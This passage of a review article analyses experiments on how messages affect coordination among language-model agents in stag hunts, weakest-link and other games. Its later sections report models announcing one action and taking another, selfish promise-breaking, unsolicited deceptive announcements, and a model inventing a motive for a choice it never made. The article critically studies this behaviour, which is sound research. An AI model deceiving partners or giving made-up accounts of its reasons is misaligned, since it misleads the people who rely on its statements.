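| **Granite** | +19.9 | −12.7 |
| **Gemma** | +11.9 | −24.3 |

After the partner chose A, the self-serving message made all four models less steady than the mutual-benefit one did. After the partner chose B, the mutual-benefit message made them less steady, although the difference for Falcon was very small. One plausible explanation is that models become less steady when a message doesn't fit what the partner has just done. Lorè and colleagues, however, don't label any combination as consistent or inconsistent, because the same action means different things in different games.

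The content of a message clearly matters, even to Granite and Gemma. Real messages may have appeared not to affect these two models because they helped after some histories and hurt after others, or because they were too similar to one another. In the stag hunt, the message's effect depended on the partner's last action in all four models. But the measure records only how likely a model is to switch, so it doesn't show whether a promise of mutual benefit makes a model more likely to choose the risky action.

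### Removing part of the message's effect inside the model

Lorè and colleagues also intervened inside Qwen and Falcon during the prisoner's dilemma. Each model processes text through 28 layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations separately for mutual-benefit messages and self-serving ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction *d* along which the model's internal state varies with the type of message.

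They then removed that direction whenever the model chose an action. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is the direction, the altered list is *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the altered list is (0, 4). The agents could write and read messages as before.

Removing the direction at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Removing it at any of the tested layers up to layer 18 didn't significantly increase switching. After the layer 22 removal, Qwen remained confident in each round but alternated between the actions, much as it had in games without messages, rather than choosing at random.

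This shows that steady play depends on something in the later layers that also differs between the two types of message, but not that the model represents the partner's intention there. The two messages favour different actions, so the direction could reflect just a leaning towards A or B. Lorè and colleagues didn't remove random directions for comparison, so disturbing these layers in other ways might have a similar effect. They ran the intervention only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the reasons for choosing A differ from those in the stag hunt.

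### Different instructions and shorter messages

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. It used the same four models and six framings, but only the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers calculated the average cooperation rate in each round, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages and measured how far the averages were from the curve. This measure can miss individual instability. If half of the agents choose A in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, the average stays flat even though every agent alternates. The later paper avoids this problem by counting each agent's switches.

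Messages made average cooperation significantly smoother in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and framing. This fell to 15 after a small change to the instructions and to 13 after more thorough rewording. Granite benefited in all six framings under all three sets of instructions, but Falcon benefited in three framings under the original instructions, two after the small change and one after the more thorough rewording.

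Rewording the instructions could also bring a model's choices closer to the smooth curve without any messages. In the business framing with no messages, Qwen's deviation from the curve was 0.41 with the original instructions and 0.13 after thorough rewording. Messages reduced the deviation to almost zero under both sets of instructions, so a large part of what messages corrected in this case depended on how the experimenters had described the game.

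Random variation in the models' output doesn't fully explain the unevenness. At temperature 0, where a program almost always picks the model's most likely output, silent Granite agents still fluctuated strongly in all six framings and silent Qwen agents in five. Messages removed most or all of this fluctuation. In the friendship framing, however, messages made Falcon agents fluctuate strongly, although silent ones had been perfectly steady. Lorè and Heydari suspect this happened because the friendly setting conflicts with payoffs that reward defection.

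When messages were limited to one word, 13 combinations improved instead of 17, and Falcon no longer benefited in any framing. In the neutral framing, one word lowered Qwen's deviation from 0.43 to 0.27, while a sentence lowered it from 0.37 to 0.06. In some networks of 50 agents, average cooperation was slightly less smooth with one-word messages than with none, so Lorè and Heydari suggest that no communication may be better than very limited communication.

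That advice doesn't apply easily to the stag hunt, where one word per agent was enough for Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups. "Stag" names an action that everyone wants to take if the others do, so it needs little explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent limited to one word has to persuade the listener to give up a gain in the current round.

### Other languages and assigned personalities

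Longer messages don't always help models coordinate. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The prompts described each agent as cooperative or selfish, and agents didn't know their partner's description.

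In the battle of the sexes, each player got 10 if both chose that player's favourite option, 7 if both chose the other player's favourite, and nothing if they chose differently. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o pairs went from almost always choosing different options to moderate coordination. With messages, GPT-4o pairs improved only slightly and ended up less coordinated than the silent pairs. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

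In the repeated English games, GPT-4o's messages averaged more than 500 characters and Llama's more than 660, which is ample room to explain a choice. But long explanations don't bring two agents closer to agreeing if each argues for a different option. Buscemi and colleagues analysed the messages' length and most common words, so their analysis doesn't show whether both agents were insisting on their favourite option or both were offering to give way.

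The effect of messages also varied with the language. In the battle of the sexes, Llama pairs earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but often earned slightly more without them in English and Arabic. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally became slightly less cooperative with messages in all three languages.

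The experimenters translated the instructions as well as the messages, so the language of the messages may not explain these differences. Each configuration had only ten runs, and the results for the battle of the sexes were particularly unstable. The differences are a reason to test coordination in the languages agents will use, but they don't show that one language works better than another.

### Numbers instead of words

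Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether the mere presence of a message is enough to help, in which case a string of numbers might help as much as a sentence. They used GPT-4o in four games, including a stag hunt. Some pairs could write freely in English and others were silent. In other conditions, agents had to communicate using exactly ten numbers, had to produce ten numbers with no stated purpose, or received random numbers from a program. As in the language study, the prompts made each agent either cooperative or selfish.

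In single-round stag hunts between a cooperative and a selfish agent, both English messages and ordinary decimal numbers sent to communicate reduced cooperation compared with silence. In the last round of ten-round games, the same kind of pair cooperated most with English messages. Pairs of cooperative agents always cooperated fully in that round, with or without messages.

The payoffs make these results harder to interpret. The paper calls them penalties, but the numbers form a stag hunt only if they are rewards. Each agent then gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets 3. With these rewards, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, so the test is harder than Lorè and colleagues' game. If the agents saw the numbers as penalties, they weren't playing a stag hunt.

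The decimal numbers that agents sent were far from random. In the single-round stag hunt, 33% of them were 4, and 73% were one of the four payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 0). Buscemi and colleagues measured randomness with entropy, scaled so that 1 means every number is equally common and 0 means the sender always uses the same one. Entropy was 0.50 when agents used decimal numbers to communicate, 0.96 when they produced them without a purpose and 0.98 when the program generated them at random. When agents tried to communicate with hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F, entropy was 0.92.

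A pattern in the sender's messages doesn't mean that the receiver understands them. An agent might send 4 simply because it is the largest payoff in its instructions, and its partner might ignore it. Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation changed from round to round under each condition, excluding pairs of cooperative agents. Over the four games, the correlation with the English condition was 0.49 when agents communicated in decimal numbers, but already 0.44 when they were silent.

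## Who hears whom, and what one false message does

In nearly all the experiments so far, each message reached every player, and everyone knew that it had. Without that shared knowledge, coordination can fail even when each player has heard enough to want to join.

Suppose a hunter has heard "stag" from all three partners. If the partners haven't heard from one another, each may still have reason to hunt hare, so the hunter also needs to know what they have heard. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement to the whole group can create common knowledge at once, while private messages may never do so.

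### Confirming the confirmation

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* how much can depend on the last missing piece of such knowledge. Two players choose between plans A and B, and only one of them can see which plan suits the circumstances. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, that player is Lizzi, and the other is Joanna. The right plan is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49.

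The following payoffs are invented, but they satisfy Rubinstein's condition that the possible loss exceeds the gain. If both choose the right plan, each gets 10. If both choose the wrong one, each gets nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 15 and the other gets nothing.

When B is right, Lizzi's computer automatically emails Joanna. Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player sees only how many emails her own computer has sent.

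1. Lizzi's computer has sent nothing. She knows that A is right and chooses it.
2. Joanna's computer has sent nothing. Either A is right (0.51), or B is right and Lizzi's email went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Joanna is 99% sure that it's the former, so she chooses A.
3. Lizzi's computer has sent one email. She knows that B is right, but she has no confirmation. Either her email went missing (1%) or it arrived and Joanna's reply went missing (0.99%). The chance that Joanna has heard nothing, and so will choose A, is therefore 50.25%. Choosing B would give Lizzi at best 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 15, or about −2.6, so she chooses A.
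4. Joanna's computer has sent one email. She knows that B is right and that Lizzi knows it. But there is a 50.25% chance that her reply went missing, which would leave Lizzi at step 3, choosing A. Joanna chooses A too.
5. Lizzi's computer has sent two emails. She now knows that Joanna received the first, but the second has probably gone missing, leaving Joanna at step 4. Lizzi chooses A again.

The same reasoning applies however long the exchange lasts. With a 1% failure rate, the computers send 100 emails on average, so both players usually know that B is right and have confirmed it dozens of times. They still choose A, just as they would without email.

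The result depends on how risky B is. With these payoffs, a player must be more than 60% sure that the other will choose B, and the missing reply can leave her just under 50% sure. A stag hunt with a hare payoff of 8 has the same problem, because a hunter must be 80% sure that the other will hunt the stag. With a hare payoff of 3, she need only be 30% sure, so she could reasonably hunt the stag without the last confirmation. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's conclusion to messages with more realistic timing and to larger groups that meet publicly but never all together.

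People may not need or use such long chains of reasoning. Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018), in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, describe a study by Thomas and colleagues in which people facing hypothetical stag hunts were most willing to take the risk when they had common knowledge. But they cite experiments by Devetag and colleagues in which two levels of knowledge produced more coordination than common knowledge did under some conditions.

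### Which networks are enough

In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe (2000) asked who has to hear from whom before a group can act together. In the model, people tell their contacts whether they are willing to take part, but they can't pass on what others have told them. A network is sufficient if everyone can take part when everyone is willing, however pessimistic they were before they talked.

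Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev sit in a ring, and each hears only from the people on either side. Each is willing to take part if at least three of the four do. Ana hears from Ben and Dev, so she knows that three people are willing. But Ben hears from Ana and Cleo, and Ana doesn't know what Cleo told him. If Cleo refused, Ben knows of only two willing people and may stay out. So Ana can't rely on Ben to take part, and she can't rely on Dev for the same reason. All four may stay out even though each knows that enough people are willing.

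Adding a link so that Ben and Dev also talk to each other solves the problem. Ana, Ben and Dev then all hear from one another, and each knows that the other two have heard enough. Cleo, Ben and Dev form a second such group. The lecture slides *Play on networks 3* (2005) list this network as one of two that are sufficient for this game and have no spare links. In the other, three people talk among themselves and the fourth hears from all three.

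Chwe shows that every sufficient network without spare links consists of groups whose members all hear one another, arranged in stages from "initial adopters" to "late adopters". The links create common knowledge within each stage and inform each stage about the earlier ones. Some networks can coordinate people better than others with far more links.

De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, shows why followers may have to hear from more people than they need to act with them. Suppose three people will act only if all three do, and a fourth will act if just one other person does. The fourth must hear from all three, because any one of them will act only after hearing from the other two.

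In De Jaegher's model, a person who wants at least *t* participants must hear from at least *t* − 1 others. In a four-player stag hunt that requires everyone, each hunter must hear from all three partners. Neither a ring nor a star, in which a central player hears everyone and the rest hear only that player, meets this condition. A group of optimists might still hunt stag on either network. De Jaegher also notes that even on a network that meets the condition, there is an equilibrium in which nobody acts.

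People have coordinated through a star network when they could talk more than once. In *Communication, Coordination and Networks* (Choi and Lee, 2009), groups of four students chose among four options. Each student had a different favourite, and nobody earned anything unless all four chose the same option. Groups succeeded 5% of the time without messages. After two rounds of messages, they succeeded 56–65% of the time in a star, in a network where everyone heard everyone, and in one where three players heard one another and the fourth heard only one of them. In a line, they succeeded 28% of the time. After five rounds, the success rate was 68–73% in the first three networks and 50% in the line.

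The students knew the network, and therefore that some messages were hidden, yet some groups still coordinated. In the star network, successful groups usually chose the central player's favourite. But the other players had at least one chance to hear the central player and adjust their own announcements. They also had no safe option, unlike players in a stag hunt.

Korkmaz and colleagues included a safe option. They tested 165 people online, each in a group of five. The participants didn't know that the other four players were programs that followed Chwe's theory. Messages brought people's choices closer to the theory's predictions, which sometimes meant less participation. In one condition where the theory predicted that nobody would take part, 86% took part without messages and 18% with them. But the programs had truthfully announced that they would stay out, so people could make the predicted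 choice without working out who had heard whom.

### When the prompt mentions hidden messages

El Mir and colleagues tested ring and star communication networks in the four-player stag hunt, with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0. Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek each broadcast one word per round, and a program decided which words each model could see. The prompt described these limits in only some games.

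| Who hears whom | All four hunt stag, limits disclosed | All four hunt stag, limits not disclosed | Individual stag choices, limits disclosed | Individual stag choices, limits not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone hears everyone** | 70% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| **Ring** | 5% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| **Star** | 0% | 80% | 24% | 88% |

When the limits were disclosed, models in the ring averaged 2.4 points a round, less than the 3 they would have earned by always hunting hare.

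El Mir and colleagues suggest that models told about hidden messages start speculating about what the unseen players intend. Another possible reason for caution, based on Chwe's theory, is that a model might trust the unseen player but doubt its neighbours, since they can't hear everyone either.

But the two sets of prompts differed in more than whether they disclosed the limits. When the limits were disclosed, the prompt also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" When the limits weren't disclosed, the prompt left out the number of players, and the program deleted the unseen players' earlier words and actions from the history.

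A model in the undisclosed ring could therefore believe it was playing with two others, both of whom had said "stag". An outer model in the undisclosed star could believe it had only one partner. The high success rates show that missing messages alone don't cause the collapse, but not how models would behave if they knew there were four players and noticed for themselves that some messages were missing.

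When everyone heard everyone, the success rate was 70% with one set of prompts and 100% with the other, so wording matters even when nothing is hidden. In the study's ordinary baseline, which gave the number of players but didn't discuss visibility, the rate was 77%. Leaving out the number of players may therefore have made models more willing to hunt stag.

The comparison within the disclosed condition is cleaner because the number of players and the question about safety stayed the same. Success fell from 70% to 5% in the ring and 0% in the star. Hiding messages and telling the models about it clearly reduced success, although the question about unseen players may have made the drop larger. To isolate the effect of disclosure, an experiment would have to give the number of players every time, omit the question and change only the sentence about who can hear whom.

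Most of the failure in the disclosed ring came from Mixtral and DeepSeek, which hunted stag 7% and 8% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama and 59% for Qwen.

El Mir and colleagues warn that telling agents how their network is arranged can undermine coordination. But hiding the arrangement helps only if the unseen players hunt stag. Models that weren't told the arrangement had no better evidence about those players than models that were, and a single hare hunter would have left the rest with nothing.

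### One agent that always says "stag"

In the study's other main set of games, every player receives every message, but one of the four players is a program that always sends the message "stag" and then hunts hare. El Mir and colleagues call it a Byzantine agent, after a classic computing problem about reaching agreement when some participants behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The program has no motive, unlike a model that chooses to lie for gain. It replaces a randomly chosen model for all five rounds of a trial.

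The stag yields a reward only if all four players hunt it, so the group's success rate is zero by construction. The experiment measures how the other players react, and the table shows how often they hunted stag.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No false agent** | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| **One false agent** | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
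| **Two false agents** | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| **One agent that hunts hare half the time** | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

El Mir and colleagues report that about half of the other agents continue to cooperate after detecting the betrayal. That figure includes the first round, before there was any betrayal to detect. From round two on, an average of 38% cooperate with one false agent and 29% with two.

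These averages combine very different models. El Mir and colleagues call a model "defection-prone" if, in more than half of its trials, it hunts hare in every round after the first betrayal. Otherwise they call it "cooperation-persistent". The table shows the number of trials in which each model permanently stopped hunting stag. Where there are two figures, they come from different groups.

| Model | Original group of four | Other groups of four | Groups of five and six |
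|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixtral** | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15, 17 of 17 | 11 of 11, 17 of 17 |
| **DeepSeek** | 19 of 19 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 14, 15 of 17 |
| **Qwen** | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15, 2 of 14 | 0 of 14, 0 of 18 |
| **Llama** | 3 of 13 | | 0 of 14, 1 of 18 |
| **GPT-4o** | | 13 of 13, 14 of 14 | 5 of 11, 5 of 16 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |

GPT-4o is defection-prone in groups of four and cooperation-persistent in larger ones. The paper marks its classification as consistent in both sets of results, although the text describes its behaviour as varying with the group. In 12 of its 27 trials in groups of four, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round. The paper counts these trials as permanent switches, but GPT-4o can't have been reacting to a betrayal, because no one had betrayed it yet.

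The 50% cut-off hides other differences. Qwen fell just short of it in one group, with 7 trials out of 15, and Claude Sonnet was just above it in the group of six. A model that returns to the stag once counts as not having given up, even if it hunts hare in all the other rounds.

In 11 trials of two-player games where Qwen's only partner was the false agent, Qwen never gave up for good. So for Qwen, at least, persistence doesn't depend on having other partners who could make up for the false agent.

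### Give up or try again

In the original group, the models that gave up earned 2.42 points a round and those that persisted earned 0.45. With a false agent present, a hare hunter always gets 3 and a stag hunter always gets 0, so a model's average depends only on how often it hunted hare. A model that hunts stag once and hare in every later round averages 2.4, and an average of 0.45 corresponds to hunting stag 85% of the time.

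Giving up on the stag is the better response to an agent that never hunts it. Mixtral's recorded reasoning in round two was sound. It identified the player that had broken its word, noted that the hunt needed all four players, and chose the certain 3 points. In round five, Qwen acknowledged four failed hunts but still took the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of "growing trust".

One failure, however, isn't enough to establish whether a model's partner will always hunt hare or has made a mistake. If four rounds remain, another attempt loses 3 points if it fails but gains 7 in each of the four rounds if it restores cooperation. If *s* is the chance of restoring cooperation, trying again is worthwhile when 28*s* > 3(1 − *s*), so *s* only has to be above about 10%. Each further broken promise makes success less likely and leaves fewer rounds in which to benefit from it.

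Mistakes could realistically happen, because models sometimes hunted hare even without a false agent. If every model gave up permanently after a single lapse, the group would never recover. Trying once or twice more before giving up would avoid both this outcome and Qwen's repeated losses.

The half-time defector, which always says "stag" but hunts hare with probability one half in each round, makes the choice harder. If the three models always hunted stag, each would average 5 points, more than the 3 from hare. But if each of the other two hunts stag with probability *q*, a model should join them only when 0.5 × *q*² > 0.3, so *q* must be above about 0.77. By round three, the models were hunting stag only 50% of the time. Hare was then the better choice for each model, although all three could have done better if they had all kept hunting stag.

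All four players hunted stag in only 12% of these rounds. The three ordinary models averaged 2.37 points and the half-time defector 2.64. El Mir and colleagues describe this as an 11% advantage, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The defector would have earned more, 3 points a round, by hunting hare every time. The models that persisted did less badly here, and the ratio between the two types' payoffs fell from 5.4 to 2.6.

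El Mir and colleagues also combined a false agent with a star, and they conclude that the two problems compound each other. The other models hunted stag 13% of the time when the false agent was at the centre and 28% when it was on the outside. But models in the disclosed star hunted stag only 24% of the time even without a false agent. If the combined games used the same prompts, the false agent did measurable harm only at the centre.

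### If three hunters were enough

The case for giving up depends on the rule that all four must hunt stag. Suppose instead that stag hunters get 10 points each whenever at least three of the four hunt stag, and hare hunters still get 3. One agent that promised stag but hunted hare could no longer block the hunt. If the other three behaved as they did in round one, all three would hunt stag about 94% of the time. They would see that one player had broken its word, but each would still get 10 points.

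Continuing to hunt stag would now be the better response. The hunt could succeed without the false agent but not without a second player, so a model that gave up in protest would reduce its own payoff from 10 to 3 and leave the two remaining stag hunters with nothing. Mixtral might not give up under this rule, since its stated reason for giving up was that the hunt needed all four players.

El Mir and colleagues call the losses of models that kept hunting stag an "alignment tax" and suggest that training models to cooperate may make them easy to exploit. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of this training from other differences between model families. If three hunters were enough to catch the stag, a single false agent would no longer cause these losses, and the models that kept hunting stag would earn the most.

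The lower requirement would also make the first attempt less risky. Hunting stag would be worthwhile for a player if each of the other three, deciding independently, were at least about 36% likely to do the same, compared with 67% when all four are needed. If the player knows that one of them will hunt hare, the other two must each be at least about 55% likely to hunt stag. Two false agents would still make success impossible.

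Under Chwe's theory, a group of four that needs only three participants also needs one fewer link than it would for unanimity, but a plain ring like Ana's would still not be enough.

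## When messages mislead

El Mir and colleagues programmed their false agent to act against its own announcements. A language model that writes its own messages can also do this, but not always to deceive. Many studies count every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, even when the model sensibly changed its plan in response to messages it had received.

### Dropping from 5 to 2

In the weakest-link game that Shi and colleagues used, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose an agent announces 5 and means it, but then hears another agent announce 2. If it believes the other agent, these are some of its options:

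| Own effort | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **5** | 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4 |
| **3** | 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0 |
| **2** | 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2 |
| **1** | 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1 |

The agent should drop its effort to 2. That earns it 6 points more than an effort of 5 and doesn't lower the others' payoffs, because the lowest effort is 2 either way. This counts as commitment breaking, even though the announcement was sincere and the agent only revised its plan.

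Breaking a promise for gain is different. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent might sincerely announce that it will order the cheap dish, then order the expensive one because it gains at the other diners' expense.

An agent can also announce something it never meant to do, for example by announcing the cheap dish when it has already decided on the expensive one. Such false announcements are usually meant to benefit the agent, but Llama's agents often announced the expensive dish when they had decided on the cheap one, which saved the other diners money.

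*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. A message deceives if it leaves the listener with less accurate beliefs than another available message would have. A lie therefore doesn't always deceive, and nobody can deceive a listener who ignores all messages. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's agents trusted each other so little that their false announcements can't have deceived anyone much.

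Agents may also promise actions they lack the means to carry out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because the promise is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it.

A single rate of dishonesty can combine very different acts. In the game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents declared whom they would attack next. Even without permission to lie, their actions didn't match 44% of their declarations. But they promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4–2% of declarations. Most mismatches were threats they didn't carry out or attacks on a different target.

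### Choosing first and speaking second

Researchers can rule out a change of plan by having the model choose its action before it writes the message. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, did this with 18 models, most of them now old. Each model chose an action, wrote a free-form message to the other player, and was told that the other player would choose after reading it. The instructions did not suggest deception.

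In about 2,600 stag hunts, models announced the risky action after choosing the safe one 244 times. They did the reverse 66 times, 27 of them by one very small model. Random errors would probably have been more evenly balanced.

Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models may have been protecting themselves by naming the option that is best for both players while taking the one without risk. But the safe action pays 10 whatever the other player does, so the false message gained the models nothing and would have left a partner who believed it with 0 instead of 10. In Charness's experiment with a similar payoff structure, nearly all the people who chose the safe action said so.

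In a competitive game, 11 of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often when the lie could still influence the other player's choice than when the other player had already chosen.

### Promises the experimenters made

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026) reports a much higher rate of broken promises. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in one-shot versions of the six games that Shi and colleagues later used for repeated play.

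The researchers assigned the promises rather than having the models make them. In each prompt, they told a model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual action and a brief reason. The other players existed only in the prompt. The researchers used the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three, four and five, so every model faced the same situations. They ran each situation five times and took the most common answer.

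On average, models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of situations. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made almost no difference.

The study sorts these departures into four classes by who would benefit if all the other players did what they announced. The last column shows how often models made such a departure when one was available.

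| Class | Model's own payoff | Result for the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | Doesn't rise | Better | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | Doesn't rise | No better | 19.3% |

The researchers chose a separate measure of the group's result for each game. In the weakest-link game, the measure is the lowest effort, so dropping from 5 to 2 after another player announces 2 counts as a win-win lie.

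### What the 56.6% measures

A model that ignored its assigned announcement would still match it by accident in half of the situations with two possible actions and in one-sixth of those with six. The number of situations in the study implies that the researchers combined each possible announcement for the model with each situation among the other players, so this holds however the model chooses. Three of the games have two actions and three have six. The model's average rate of "lying" would therefore be

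(3 × 50% + 3 × 83.3%) ÷ 6 = 66.7%

GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%. The average of 56.6% is about ten points lower, so the models gave only a little weight to the announcements assigned to them.

In the weakest-link game, the model's announcement and the lowest announcement among the others can each take six values, which makes 36 situations. In six of them the two numbers are equal, and the model does best by playing the number it announced. In the other 30, or 83%, it does best by switching to the others' lowest number.

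GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each lied 83% of the time in this game, and all of their departures were win-win. They changed their effort whenever doing so could help them and otherwise did what they had said. In half of the 30 situations, the model's assigned number was below everyone else's, so its best response was to work harder than it had "promised", which raises everyone's payoff.

Qwen3-30B looked the most honest in this game, departing from its announcement in only 3–6% of situations. It also played worst, because it usually kept to its assigned effort when matching the others would have earned it a higher payoff.

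The 56.6% is therefore not evidence that models can't reach efficient equilibria by talking. The weakest-link results are mildly encouraging because several models act on what others announce. But the results don't show whether those models would announce a high effort themselves or whether their announcements would be reliable.

Agents can still fail to coordinate if they all act on the announcements at once. Suppose three agents announce 5, 5 and 2. The two that announced 5 hear the 2 and switch to 2. The third hears two 5s and switches to 5. It then earns −4, while the others earn 2 each. Another round of messages, or an agent that considered how the others would react to its announcement, might have prevented this.

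The study does find models breaking promises for gain in the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, where every departure that benefits the model hurts the group. In the public goods game, GPT-5 made a selfish departure in 83% of situations, the same rate as a player that contributes nothing regardless of what it announces. But neither game has an efficient equilibrium that messages could help players select.

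The models didn't write their own announcements, so the 56.6% can't include any that a model wrote without meaning to carry out. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* argues that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own too. The weakest-link results from the later repeated games give some reason for doubt. There, GPT-5.2 broke 15% of the announcements it wrote, Llama-4-Maverick 25% and Claude Opus 4.6 none. With assigned announcements in groups of the same size, the rates were 83% for GPT-5, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model versions differ, and agents in the repeated games could learn from earlier rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

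### Whether the models mentioned the promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also examined whether models acknowledged departing from their announcements. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning in 20,428 such cases on a 1-to-5 scale. The shares below combine all nine models.

| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | No mention of the announcement | 50% |
| **2** | The announcement, but not the departure from it | 4% |
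| **3** | The departure, in neutral terms such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
| **4** | Explicit words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 5% |
| **5** | Strategic reasoning, for example about privacy or whether others will also deviate | 12% |

GPT-5-mini didn't mention the announcement in 83% of its cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. The study concludes that most promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoff than deliberate deceit.

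That is plausible, but a model asked for a brief reason has little cause to discuss an announcement it didn't write. The top score also covers both caution and manipulation. In one case with that score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "announced" a catch of two fish but took none because it feared the others might catch more than they had said and make the fish stock collapse.

Another top-scoring explanation from the same model reads, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more." The researchers had chosen the 0, so Claude invented a motive for a choice it hadn't made. A model's account of why it broke a promise can't be accepted without other evidence, even when it is incriminating.

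### When one player knows which game it is

So far, all the players have known the payoffs. If only one of them does, an offer to cooperate may come from a player who wants to reach the efficient equilibrium or from one who wants to exploit a trusting partner.

McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, tested this with 150 people. Two players each decided whether to enter a market. If both entered, each got 2, and if both stayed out, each got 4. A player who stayed out alone got nothing. Only the payoff for entering alone varied:

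| Situation | Payoff for entering alone | How sure a player must be that the other will stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma (both versions)** | 6 | Entering is always better |
| **Stag hunt in version 1** | 3 | More than 67% |
| **Stag hunt in version 2** | 1 | More than 40% |

The players chose between going in and staying out, which corresponds to hunting stag. Player A knew whether the round was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, while player B knew only which of the two games had a 70% chance of being played. In half of the sessions, A could send B the message "in" or "out" before they chose.

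In a single prisoner's dilemma, A wants to enter and have B stay out, which gives A 6 instead of 2. A therefore has a reason to say "out" whether it plans to enter or stay out, so B can't tell from the message which A will do.

B also needs more trust in A to stay out when the game might be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B knows that a stag hunt is 70% likely and expects A to enter whenever the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *s* is the chance that A stays out in a stag hunt, B's expected payoff from staying out is 0.7 × 4*s* = 2.8*s*. B's expected payoff from entering is 2 + 0.7*s* in version 1 and 2 − 0.7*s* in version 2. B should stay out only if *s* is above 95% in version 1 or 57% in version 2. If the game were certain to be a stag hunt, these thresholds would be 67% and 40%.

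Messages made a large difference only in version 2. The table shows how often both players stayed out.

| | Stag hunt 70% likely, silence → messages | Prisoner's dilemma 70% likely, silence → messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 42% → 32% | 25% → 16% |
| **Version 2** | 35% → 85% | 6% → 68% |

The declines in version 1 were not statistically significant. McDaniel can't say whether version 2 did better because staying out was less risky or because a player who meant to enter a stag hunt had no reason to lie about it. The two stag hunts differ in both respects.

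Some informed players misled their partners. When they knew that a round of version 2 was a prisoner's dilemma, they sent the message "out" 87% of the time but stayed out only 67% of the time. So in at least a fifth of these rounds, they sent "out" and then entered.

Overall, though, lying didn't give A, the informed player, an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma rounds of version 2, messages raised A's average payoff from 3.11 to 3.55 and B's from 1.81 to 3.24. A gained mostly because the pair cooperated more, and its lead over B shrank. In version 1, A earned less with messages than without them.

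The design discouraged lying. Partners stayed together for 16 rounds, swapped roles every four rounds and learned after each round which game they had played. A player who lied in one round therefore faced the same partner in the next, and that partner knew about the lie.

Language models were much less open in a game played only once. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, and anyone who enters the fourth loses a point. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two sharing get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. Only one agent knows which room is dangerous.

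If all four agents avoid the dangerous room and spread out, two of them must share, and the average payoff is 1.5. If one enters the dangerous room, the other three can each have a food room alone and get 2. The informed agent can therefore benefit from another agent's mistake.

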